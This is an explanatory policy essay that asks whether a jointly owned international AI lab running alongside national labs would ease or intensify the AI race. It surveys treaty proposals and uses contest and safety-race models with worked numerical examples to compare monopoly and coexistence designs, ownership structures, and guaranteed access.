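# Whether a joint international AI lab alongside national labs would slow or speed the AI race

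## What a joint lab alongside national labs is, and what counts as racing

A joint international AI lab is one that several states own, fund or govern together. Researchers and policy institutes have proposed such labs since at least 2023. Some proponents want to build very powerful AI under shared control, while others want to study how to make AI safe, or to free their countries from dependence on American and Chinese companies. National labs now do nearly all of this work. A national lab here means any developer, public or private, that answers to one state and whose results mainly serve it, so OpenAI counts as an American national lab although the US government does not own it.

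Much of the interest in joint labs comes from worry about a race. Racing means spending more, moving faster or taking fewer precautions because a rival might develop advanced AI first. Whether a joint lab would ease or intensify a race depends first on what happens to the national labs once it opens.

### Monopoly and coexistence

Under a monopoly design, only the joint lab may develop AI above some threshold of capability or computing power. Under a coexistence design, national labs continue advanced development alongside the joint lab. According to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of notes from the research organisation Forethought, proposals for an international project to manage AI risk generally require all frontier AI (the most capable in existence at a given time, including unreleased systems) to be developed inside the project. Coexistence is therefore the less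 common design in this literature.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most complete monopoly. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do essentially every economically useful task people can. The consortium would run one secure facility, and an immediate global moratorium would outlaw training AI above a set amount of computing power anywhere else. To maintain the moratorium, member states would have to monitor and control specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100, which most commercial buyers could purchase at the time without anyone tracking them.

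*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is a good example of coexistence. It argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with real AI capacity but behind the United States and China, can produce frontier models and needs to do so to safeguard its members' sovereignty. These countries cannot close OpenAI or China's DeepSeek, so their lab would start alongside all its existing competitors.

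The best statement of what coexistence gives up is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which tentatively proposes a project whose members would stop training frontier models outside it. The plan is for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need a two-thirds vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty allows an exception to the limit on outside training. A member could use more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the count of arithmetic steps in a training run) with the project's approval, under oversight to verify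 that the new model was not acquiring the ability to automate AI research.

Forethought ranks "at least a short-term monopoly" second only to political feasibility among the things such a project needs. The main reason is that a developer would benefit greatly from being able to stop work for even a few months during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A lab with close competitors loses ground when it pauses. If it has a two-month lead and stops for three months to study a worrying result, it falls to second place. A monopolist could also hold back the uses of AI with the most military or economic value and speed up others, while a competing lab would lose customers and backers by doing so.

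The remaining reason is security, since a monopolist would find it easier to protect the weights. This makes sense if few organisations hold weights worth stealing. If national labs coexist with the joint lab, a spy who fails at the joint lab can try the national ones. But the advantage comes from exclusivity, and international membership may reduce it. Forethought concedes that more participants could make information security harder than in a project run by the United States alone.

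A joint lab that coexists with national labs has no legal monopoly, so it has no right to stop the others. It could still get some of the practical benefits through a de facto monopoly, which Forethought would also accept. With a large enough lead, the joint lab could pause and still be ahead when it resumed, but it would not have this option if it started from behind.

### What treaty proposals leave to national labs

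Several proposed treaties provide for a joint lab, and most of them mix the two designs. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, places the lab in a protocol on AI safety that sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk. Each state may regulate systems of negligible risk as it likes. Where the risk is manageable, developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common global standards. Only the joint lab may train and run systems of "tolerable" risk. Nobody may build systems above that tier until better safety methods bring the risk down.

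National labs may therefore continue, but only up to a limit that changes with the science. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe two cases. If capabilities advance slowly and control techniques improve, few or no models would be reserved for the joint lab, and the restriction would barely affect national labs. If capabilities advance quickly and nobody can reliably control the results, many of the most advanced models would be reserved for the joint lab, and even the joint lab would refrain from building the most powerful ones. The same treaty could lead to almost complete coexistence or to a near-monopoly. When scientists disagree, the proposal relies on the most conservative risk estimates, which makes a near-monopoly more likely. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say they reserve the "tolerable" tier for the joint lab to avoid race dynamics, in which competing companies or countries cut corners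 on safety. That argument depends on excluding competitors from the tier, so it doesn't support a joint lab that lets them compete there.

The draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, written by Tolga Bilge, sets limits on AI models by computing power. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), it would prohibit any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and make a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the only developer of models between 10²³ FLOP and that ceiling. The lab would also study safety and alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. National labs could build models only up to 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the level above which the European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models in its "systemic risk" category.

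A fixed compute threshold restricts national labs less over time, because more efficient algorithms produce better models with the same computing power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a national lab limited to 10²³ FLOP could, after four years, match performance that once required 10²⁵ FLOP. Unless the parties keep lowering the threshold, a joint lab's monopoly gradually turns into coexistence with national labs.

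CIGI returned to the idea in October 2025 with *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), which considers the lab's functions and governance, how it would prevent leaks, and how it would respond if its own work revealed a threat to global security. The paper takes Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities for the most dangerous pathogens, as a precedent. It also compares the joint lab with an "AGI Manhattan Project", a national crash programme modelled on the wartime atomic bomb effort. The paper's published summary does not address whether national labs may continue. The comparison fits either design, since a government might join the joint lab instead of running a crash programme, or do both.

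### Who joins, and what the lab does

Coexistence labs differ in membership. A rivals' joint lab includes the leading competitors. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes one. An outsiders' joint lab brings together states that are behind and want to catch up or reduce their dependence. The Oxford blueprint describes one, and the French presidency announced another, a European lab, in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The European lab aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Some plans fall between the two types. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) favours a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, which would include one of the two leaders and compete with the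 other.

Proposed joint labs also differ in what they would do. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project, which would do only safety research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop or distribute cutting-edge systems, largely to benefit societies that lack them. The safety project would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models to work on reducing AI's risks, possibly alongside industry's own efforts. It would not add a competitor at the frontier, but it would need models that private companies control. Ho and colleagues doubt that it could get adequate access to them, or that moving safety researchers out of the frontier labs would be worthwhile.

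They also rate whether each function of an international institution might serve particular aims. One aim is managing geopolitical risk factors, such as the fear that a country will lose its competitive position if it regulates. For that aim, they give safety research a "no" and joint frontier development a "maybe". They give a "yes" only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, and a coexistence lab on its own does neither.

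Almost every lab described so far has been called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under that label. The Future of Life Institute (2024) used it for a megaproject that would centralise the training of frontier models in one facility. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, used it for a merger of frontier efforts into a single highly secure project. *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes a European lab that would build trustworthy models at a cost of 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Chatham House, the London institute, applied the label to a body that might broker access to companies' models so that researchers could test and compare them. Supporters of a CERN for AI may therefore disagree about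 whether OpenAI should keep training frontier models at all.

### Three measures of racing

People who say a race is heating up may mean any of three things. Total effort is the money, computing power and staff that all labs together put into advanced AI. Speed at the frontier is how fast the world's best system improves, whoever owns it. Skipped precautions are the tests, security measures and pauses that a lab skips because a rival is close behind.

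Each lab's research effort and the total risk can move in opposite directions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing labs that each choose what share of their computing power to put into research. When the hazard of each new frontier is fixed, adding labs can lower the share each one chooses, yet total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. In a hypothetical example, two equal labs each devote 50 percent of their computing power to research, which together equals one lab's full computing power. If a third lab of the same size joins and all three cut back to 40 percent, the total rises to 1.2 times one lab's computing power, although anyone watching a single lab would conclude that the race had eased.

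Forethought's plan would speed up AI development but is meant to allow more precaution. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get decisively ahead of everyone else. Forethought admits this would bring AGI sooner, but it prefers an earlier arrival under a developer who can stop and start to a later one under developers who cannot. If outsiders instead spend billions on a catch-up lab to reach a level the leaders have already passed, they add to total effort but don't change the speed at the frontier unless the leaders respond.

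All three measures are hard to interpret without knowing a government's motive. A government that builds data centres because its hospitals need them is spending more but not racing. Judging whether a government is racing requires some idea of what it would have spent without a rival, as well as its actual budget. Crowding out, where a joint lab's effort causes national effort to fall, is similarly hard to identify, because a national budget may shrink for other reasons.

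Who is racing whom also matters, because states that share a lab may compete less with one another and harder with everyone else. Belfield considers what would happen if allied countries withheld resources from a US-only project and gave them to a joint one. The joint project could become competitive with the American one, which would mean more racing between the United States and its allies. The move would in any case slow the American project and shrink its lead over China. If the United States led the joint project instead, much of that competition between allies would disappear. The United States and its allies would also have a clear lead, since they are the main or only producers of the most advanced chips and are jointly well ahead in talent.

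How outsiders would react to such a lead is much less certain. Forethought thinks a larger lead could give the coalition room to pause and relieve the pressure to develop dangerous military applications. It also warns that a coalition is less likely than a UN-led project to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. Belfield suggests that an adversary may find it harder to present a joint project as an illegitimate unilateral one. But joint ownership will do little to reassure a state that expects to lose the race.

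### The claims in dispute

Supporters of having a joint lab alongside national labs say it would pool talent and money that countries now split among separate programmes. They expect the national labs to pick up its safety norms. They also argue that a state with a share in the joint lab would have less reason to fear falling behind, and so would feel less need to hurry.

Critics reply that a joint lab only adds another competitor if no existing lab closes. They also warn of leakage, meaning that models, methods or know-how could pass from the joint lab to its members' national programmes or to non-members. And they suspect that governments would use membership to justify, excuse or hide their own national programmes.

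## What race models predict when a shared lab is added

Economists usually model a race as a contest in which competitors spend resources to win a prize, and whoever spends more has better odds but no guarantee. Contest models are too simple to forecast how the United States or China would respond to a joint lab, but they are useful for checking arguments because anyone can inspect and change the assumptions. Critics claim that a joint lab just adds a competitor. In the simplest contest model, that is true if outsiders own the lab but not if the existing competitors own it.

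### Two national labs and a newcomer

That model is the Tullock contest, named after the American economist Gordon Tullock. Lab i buys an amount of effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit. It wins a prize worth V with a probability equal to its share of total effort, X. Its expected profit is

V × xᵢ / X − cᵢ × xᵢ

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) defend contest models of technology races because these models leave the result partly to chance, and in research a weaker team sometimes succeeds first.

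Each lab adds effort until the expected gain from one more unit equals its cost. If lab i contributes xᵢ of the total effort X, one more unit raises its probability of winning by (X − xᵢ)/X². The lab therefore stops when V(X − xᵢ)/X² = cᵢ, where V is the value of winning and cᵢ is the lab's cost per unit of effort. If n labs all have a unit cost of 1, each spends (n − 1)V/n².

If the prize is worth 100, two national labs spend 25 each, or 50 in all. If an equally efficient outsider joins, each of the three spends 22.2 and the total rises to 66.7. The national labs cut back because each unit of effort now adds less to their chance of winning, but the outsider adds far more than they cut. With ten equal labs, each would spend only 9, but the total would reach 90% of the prize's value.

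Most outsiders would be less efficient than the leaders. Adding up all the labs' stopping conditions gives a total effort of (n − 1)V divided by the sum of their unit costs. If the outsider's unit cost is 1.5, total effort is 200/3.5, or 57.1. Each national lab supplies 24.5, and the outsider supplies 8.2 at a cost of 12.2 and wins about one time in seven. If the outsider's unit cost is 2 or more, it stays out and the national labs' effort doesn't change, because with total effort at 50, a newcomer's first unit of effort is worth only 100/50 = 2.

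An outsiders' joint lab might therefore add much less to the race than critics fear. But governments may fund a lab that loses money in this sense, because they want independence from foreign suppliers as well as a chance at the prize. So it is better to model a publicly funded lab by fixing its effort in advance and seeing how the national labs respond.

### Who owns the joint lab

Suppose the joint lab's effort, y, is 20 and the two rivals own it, splitting anything it wins equally. The first rival's expected profit is

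V × (x₁ + y/2) / X − x₁, where X = x₁ + x₂ + y

One more unit of national effort is now worth V(x₂ + y/2)/X², and the rival stops when this equals 1. The two rivals are identical, so each controls half of total effort once its share of the joint lab counts, which means that x₂ + y/2 = X/2. The stopping condition becomes V/(2X) = 1, so X = V/2. Writing x for the effort of each national lab, this is

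2x + y = V/2

With V = 100 and y = 20, each national lab spends 15. Total effort is still 50.

If an outsider owns the same lab, the stopping condition is V(x + 20)/(2x + 20)² = 1. Each national lab then spends 22.7, and the total is 65.3. Together, the national labs cut their spending by less than 5 units in response to the new lab's 20.

Ownership makes this difference because a lab that adds effort takes expected winnings from every other lab in the contest. If outsiders own the joint lab, a national lab's country gains everything the national lab takes from it. If that country owns half of the joint lab, it was already due half of those winnings, so its national lab has less reason to add effort. Each rival ends up with 15 units of effort at home and 10 in the joint lab, the same 25 it had before. Joint effort replaces national effort one for one until the joint lab reaches 50 units,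 when the national labs spend nothing. Any larger joint budget raises total effort.

| Contest for a prize of 100 | Each national lab | Additional lab | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two national labs only | 25 | none | 50 |
| Outsider with unit cost 1 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| Outsider with unit cost 1.5 | 24.5 | 8.2 | 57.1 |
| Outsider with unit cost 2 or more | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Joint lab fixed at 20, rivals own all of it | 15 | 20 | 50 |
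| Joint lab fixed at 20, rivals own half of it | 19.3 | 20 | 58.5 |
| Joint lab fixed at 20, outsiders own all of it | 22.7 | 20 | 65.3 |

Many real proposals, such as Belfield's partnership, would have mixed ownership. Suppose the United States owns half of such a lab, allies with no national labs of their own hold the rest, and China has no share. American national effort falls from 25 to 14.3, but Chinese effort falls only from 25 to 24.3. Total effort is 58.5, the same as if the United States and China had together owned that half. The lab therefore sharply reduces racing within the bloc but has little effect on the race between blocs.

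Even if the rivals fully own the joint lab, total effort stays the same. Each government could truthfully report that it had cut its national programme by 40 percent while total effort remained at 50 units. For the total to fall, the members would also have to share what their national labs win, which is closer to a guarantee of access than to joint ownership of one lab.

The calculation also assumes that the joint lab's budget is already paid. If the two members fund it at the same unit cost, each contributes 10 and spends 15 at home, for the same total of 25 as without the joint lab. Neither member gains by contributing voluntarily. An extra unit in the joint lab benefits both owners equally, so each one's expected winnings stay the same, while an extra unit at home takes some of the rival's. A treaty would therefore have to bind members to their contributions. If the joint lab could buy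 effort more cheaply than the national labs, membership would save money, but total effort would remain 50.

### Precautions, enmity and the number of teams

Labs in the Tullock contest don't choose how safe to be, so it can't show whether they skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

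A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI succeeds, the first team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Cutting precautions a little makes a team more likely to win, and winning matters more to it when enmity is high. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If μ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. Doubling the number of teams therefore cuts precautions as much as doubling the enmity.

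The table below gives the formulas' values when μ is 2. This means the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
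| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |

A third team makes disaster more likely in every column if enmity stays at 1. If enmity also falls by half, three teams are no more dangerous than two were, and in two of the columns they are safer. The break-even point is an enmity of roughly two-thirds, so a joint lab could add a competitor and still reduce danger if it also made the competitors more than about a third less hostile.

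Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams as the most helpful way to reduce their number, and they list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity. Both suggestions support a joint lab only if the national labs close. A joint lab that runs alongside them adds a team, so it can help only by reducing enmity. Members would probably mind losing to the joint lab less than losing to a rival's national lab. But the model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it can't show how much this would help if the national labs still feared each other.

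Extra teams are not always harmful in this model. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, adding a third team lowers the probability of disaster from 4.7 to 3.1 percent. This exception depends on teams keeping their capabilities secret, which would be harder if rivals' researchers worked side by side in a shared lab.

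### What rivals learn about each other

In the first two rows of the table, danger rises from left to right as teams learn more. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts precautions to stay ahead if it sees that the second team is close behind. Two capable teams that would have been careful without this information can become reckless when they learn they are nearly level. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, though they add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

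Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the model and found that the effect can reverse. In the original, the team with the highest score always wins, but in their version a state with a lower score may win by luck, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead matters. Compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, one in which both capabilities are public is more dangerous when decisiveness is high and safer when it is low. In their main numerical example, the switch comes at a decisiveness of 6.

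The race to build intercontinental missiles is their best historical case of dangerous ignorance. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race is their example of the opposite danger. Sputnik publicly showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the government hurried a satellite programme that President Eisenhower had not treated as urgent.

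A joint lab that let members see each other's abilities clearly could prevent a mistake like the one about missiles, but it could also reveal a close race. Which danger is greater for AI depends on how much a small lead is worth. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, and under the model it would then be better to keep abilities private.

That conclusion comes from a race run only once, in which nobody can respond to what a rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as alignment research and institutions improve. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

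If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, they pace themselves, meaning that a leader that has gone too far ahead of safety pauses until safety or its rival catches up. For risks in between, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for some time before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Information about rivals could increase danger in the one-round race, but here it helps the firms restrain each other. A joint lab would bring this benefit only if members could see inside each other's national labs, since a rival would hide its progress there.

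The competitors in both kinds of model calculate correctly, which people often fail to do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development against a competitor. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Participants were also more likely to choose it again after a round in which both sides had chosen it. An outsiders' joint lab would start behind, so if its directors behaved like these participants, it would be under more pressure to skip precautions than the labs it was chasing. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it counts against assuming that whoever is behind will accept second place.

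### A careful lab among faster rivals

Supporters of a joint lab often expect it to be more careful than its rivals, and some recent models examine how one cautious competitor would affect the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts some from safety to speed. But the paper finds that "cautious public entry", the addition of a new public lab that prioritizes safety, can improve welfare in some environments.

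UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains the reasoning in its summary of the paper. When one developer credibly commits to moving slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. A government-sponsored project could have this effect on private firms. This result comes closest here to supporting a coexistence lab, but it depends on the commitment being credible. Governments that founded a joint lab to catch up would struggle to convince anyone that they would hold it back.

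*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts, in the main version of its model, that adding labs makes each one race harder, because each counts a smaller share of the total hazard as its own and has more rivals to win the prize from. Each lab puts 11 percent of its computing power into research when there are two labs, 50 percent when there are three and 95 percent when there are four. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The model assumes a 75 percent risk for three labs racing at full speed, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact percentages.

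The paper also calculates what happens if one of the three labs almost stops its research. Its two rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is only 27 percent of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve. Near the point where all labs run at the same speed, rivals respond to one lab's restraint by slowing only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times the value that every lab keeps if it survives, where n is the number of labs. When the prize is smaller, they speed up. The threshold is 3 for three labs and 8 for four, so one lab's restraint is more likely to make its rivals speed up as the number of labs grows.

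Even if a joint lab did only safety research, national labs could respond to its safer methods by going faster. In the same model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if no lab changed speed. The three labs instead increase their research to 61 percent of computing power, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases where safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, though racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

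Publishing everything has a much larger effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. If every lab releases its findings about capabilities at once, no lab can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace a common rule would set. AI then takes 69 months instead of 18 to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists. A joint lab that published only its own work would fall well short of this slowdown, because national labs could read that work and keep their own discoveries private.

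A reputation for safety may also give the joint lab a reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which can arise when players invest different amounts in safety research and so expect different chances of a safe outcome. A joint lab with the best safety team could conclude that everyone would be better off if it finished first. The paper models a race between two identical players, though it acknowledges that the real race may include private companies and smaller states. Like other two-player models, it can't show what happens when the competitors also own a lab together.

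### When winning may not be worth much

In the Tullock contest, the prize is worth 100 no matter who wins or how. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a fixed prize is the wrong model for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. States would race to build it only if they expected it to give the first owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival could attack to stop such a powerful technology from being finished, its developers could lose control of it, or a few people could use it to take over the winning state.

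Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, two states receive 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. Each state would therefore prefer to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing no matter what the other does. If Katzke and Futerman are right, states most need evidence that their rivals are holding back. A joint lab alongside national labs provides little of this evidence by itself, since every member keeps a national programme that could be racing.

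The prize also depends on how badly the loser fares. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who each choose between racing and a moratorium. The winner of a safe race receives 1 and the loser 1 − W, where W measures the winner's advantage. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a player's odds of winning, but by less when technological progress is more uncertain. If W is small or progress is mostly luck, racing adds danger for little gain, and self-interest can favour a moratorium. A joint lab could reduce W by giving losers a share of the benefits. In the Tullock contest, that would be equivalent to a smaller prize, and effort would fall in proportion.

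Adding a joint lab could push the number of competitors past the point where they expect to gain from AGI, without stopping the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them even if they stayed out, and racing at least gives them a chance of winning. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes a catastrophe more or less likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris notes that extra resources can make AI safer when there are few firms, because developers can afford to spend more on safety as well as on speed.

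## Whether guaranteed access to a shared frontier lab removes the reason to race

A state that will share in whatever its rival builds has less to gain from building it first. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, philosopher Simon Goldstein and law professor Peter Salib use this idea to argue that the United States and China could stop racing without giving up advanced AI if they jointly ran the best lab in the world.

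### From free copies to a joint lab

Goldstein and Salib first reject disarmament. Building fewer missiles frees money for schools and hospitals, but a country that stops building frontier AI loses new medicines and economic growth along with a weapon. They conclude that neither government would agree to stop.

Goldstein and Salib base their alternative on the fact that a model is computer code, which one country can use without preventing another from using it. A copy costs almost nothing, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at any time by sending its latest model. If both always had the best model, neither could dominate the other militarily, and neither would gain much by winning the race. A promise to send copies would not be credible on its own, because a government could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. They think a joint lab solves this problem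 as long as it stays ahead of every other lab, because each country would get the best model from an organisation it co-owned and would not have to rely on its rival's honesty.

The lab would merge two of the most successful American and Chinese labs, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investments into it so it could quickly gather the world's largest stock of computing power and offer the highest pay. It would train one base model, then fine-tune two versions, one for each country's political context and values. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs. An earlier essay by Goldstein and Salib (2025), *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, also proposes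 an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control, and equal shares of the profits through taxes.

Other national labs could keep operating alongside the joint lab, but the plan works only if they stay behind it. The earlier essay suggests that the two countries would need to know relatively little about these labs while the joint lab led.

### Access as insurance

The contest model shows how much access could matter. Suppose the loser of a race for a prize worth V still receives a share s of it, because the joint lab's model does much of what the winner's can do. The winner keeps the full V, since copying a model doesn't use it up. A rival's expected profit is then

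sV + (1 − s)V × xᵢ / X − xᵢ

Each rival receives sV whatever happens, so it competes only for the remaining (1 − s)V. Each of two equal rivals then spends (1 − s)V/4. With V = 100:

| Loser's share of the prize, s | Each national lab spends | Both national labs spend | Joint budget that would bring the total back to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 5 | 45 |

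Joint ownership alone left total effort at 50, because a country still lost everything that its rival's national lab won. Guaranteed access insures against that loss. But the joint lab's budget also counts towards total effort, as the last column shows. If the countries spend 45 on a lab that brings s to 0.9, spending moves from the national labs to the joint lab and the total stays the same.

Reducing the reward for speed could have an even larger effect, based on the calibrated model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. When a head start counts half as much towards winning the commercial prize, the model's three labs cut research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. When a head start doesn't count at all, research falls to 0.3 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent. The modeled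 labs are companies competing for customers, and a government that fears military defeat may respond less.

A treaty can guarantee access to the joint lab's models, but it can't guarantee the value of s, because the lab can share only the models it has. If a secret national lab gets ahead, the loser has the second-best model, and s is that model's value relative to the best one.

### Secret national labs

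Even a small secret programme could undo the insurance if a short lead is valuable enough. Suppose both rivals run secret programmes, and spending 5 units puts a country a month ahead of the joint lab. If being a month behind loses a country 10 percent of the prize, s falls to 0.9 and only 2.5 units are worth spending, so both countries would let their programmes shrink. If it loses a country 30 percent, s falls to 0.7 and 7.5 units become worth spending. That larger programme would put its owner further ahead and lower s again, until both countries were back to spending 25 units. These numbers are invented, but in this example the same joint lab could calm a race or fail to hold it back, depending on how much a month's lead is worth.

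Goldstein and Salib accept that each country would worry about the other racing in secret. But they argue that rivals can monitor each other, as the United States and Russia did when they verified cuts in their nuclear forces under the New START treaty. They also expect the most powerful systems to need industrial facilities too large to hide. They argue that this holds even though DeepSeek matched a strong American model with a smaller cluster, because DeepSeek could build something far better with a massive one. And the two countries would need to monitor only the very best models.

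Satellite images can help reveal a hidden data centre, but they can't show what the chips inside a known one are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* treats serving customers and doing research as uses of the same chips, so a country that received half of a huge stock of inference compute would also have the hardware for a secret training run. A secret lab could also start from its copy of the joint lab's model, and would only need to improve on it.

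AI capabilities are harder to verify than missile numbers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of their capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They also expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, which would weaken the argument that a secret programme would be easy to notice. Verification under New START also broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib concede this and reply that it makes reducing tensions more urgent, but a joint lab would have to survive the same kind of crisis.

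Inspectors could check workloads inside large data centres in both countries. That would do more to keep s high than anything the joint lab could do alone, but it would also make the proposal mainly a monitoring agreement, with the lab as a secondary part.

### What a few months are worth

A lead of a few months matters most when AI speeds up AI research. In the 18-month scenario used in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab working at full speed needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the model's capability scale and only about three to cover the second. A lab three months behind is only halfway up the scale when the leader finishes. Early in the period, the same three-month gap makes much less difference.

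Goldstein and Salib address this possibility in their earlier essay. They say a race may have "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before, so a country that is clearly winning has good reason to press on. But they argue that when two countries are nearly level, neither gains much from a small extra investment, and each can cancel the other's gains by matching them.

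The argument works only if each country can see what it has to match. If one makes progress in secret, the other may not learn of the lead until it has started to compound. The best reply is that the joint lab's own lead would compound faster. If it had the most computing power and the best researchers, it would automate its research sooner than any national lab could, and a secret programme would fall further behind every month.

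But a joint lab that protects its members in this way has to move very fast. National spending might fall while the world's best system improved faster than before. Goldstein and Salib expect the lab to manage the risk of losing control of AI more responsibly than two racing states would. It would find it hard to pause for safety, though, because if it paused for longer than its lead over the national labs, its members would lose that protection unless those labs agreed to wait too.

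### Chips and the power to cut off access

Both countries can have a copy of the joint lab's model, but a chip in a Chinese data centre can't also serve an American user. Splitting inference compute equally would therefore mean taking some from the country that has more. If the United States kept far more chips, the joint lab's model would protect it better than it would protect China. Suppose that the loser's share is 0.9 for the United States and 0.3 for China. In the contest model, the United States then spends 1.1 and China 7.7. Total national spending is still far below 50, because the United States has little to gain from winning and doesn't compete hard. But China would account for most of the spending, and Americans might take that as proof that it had joined the lab in bad faith.

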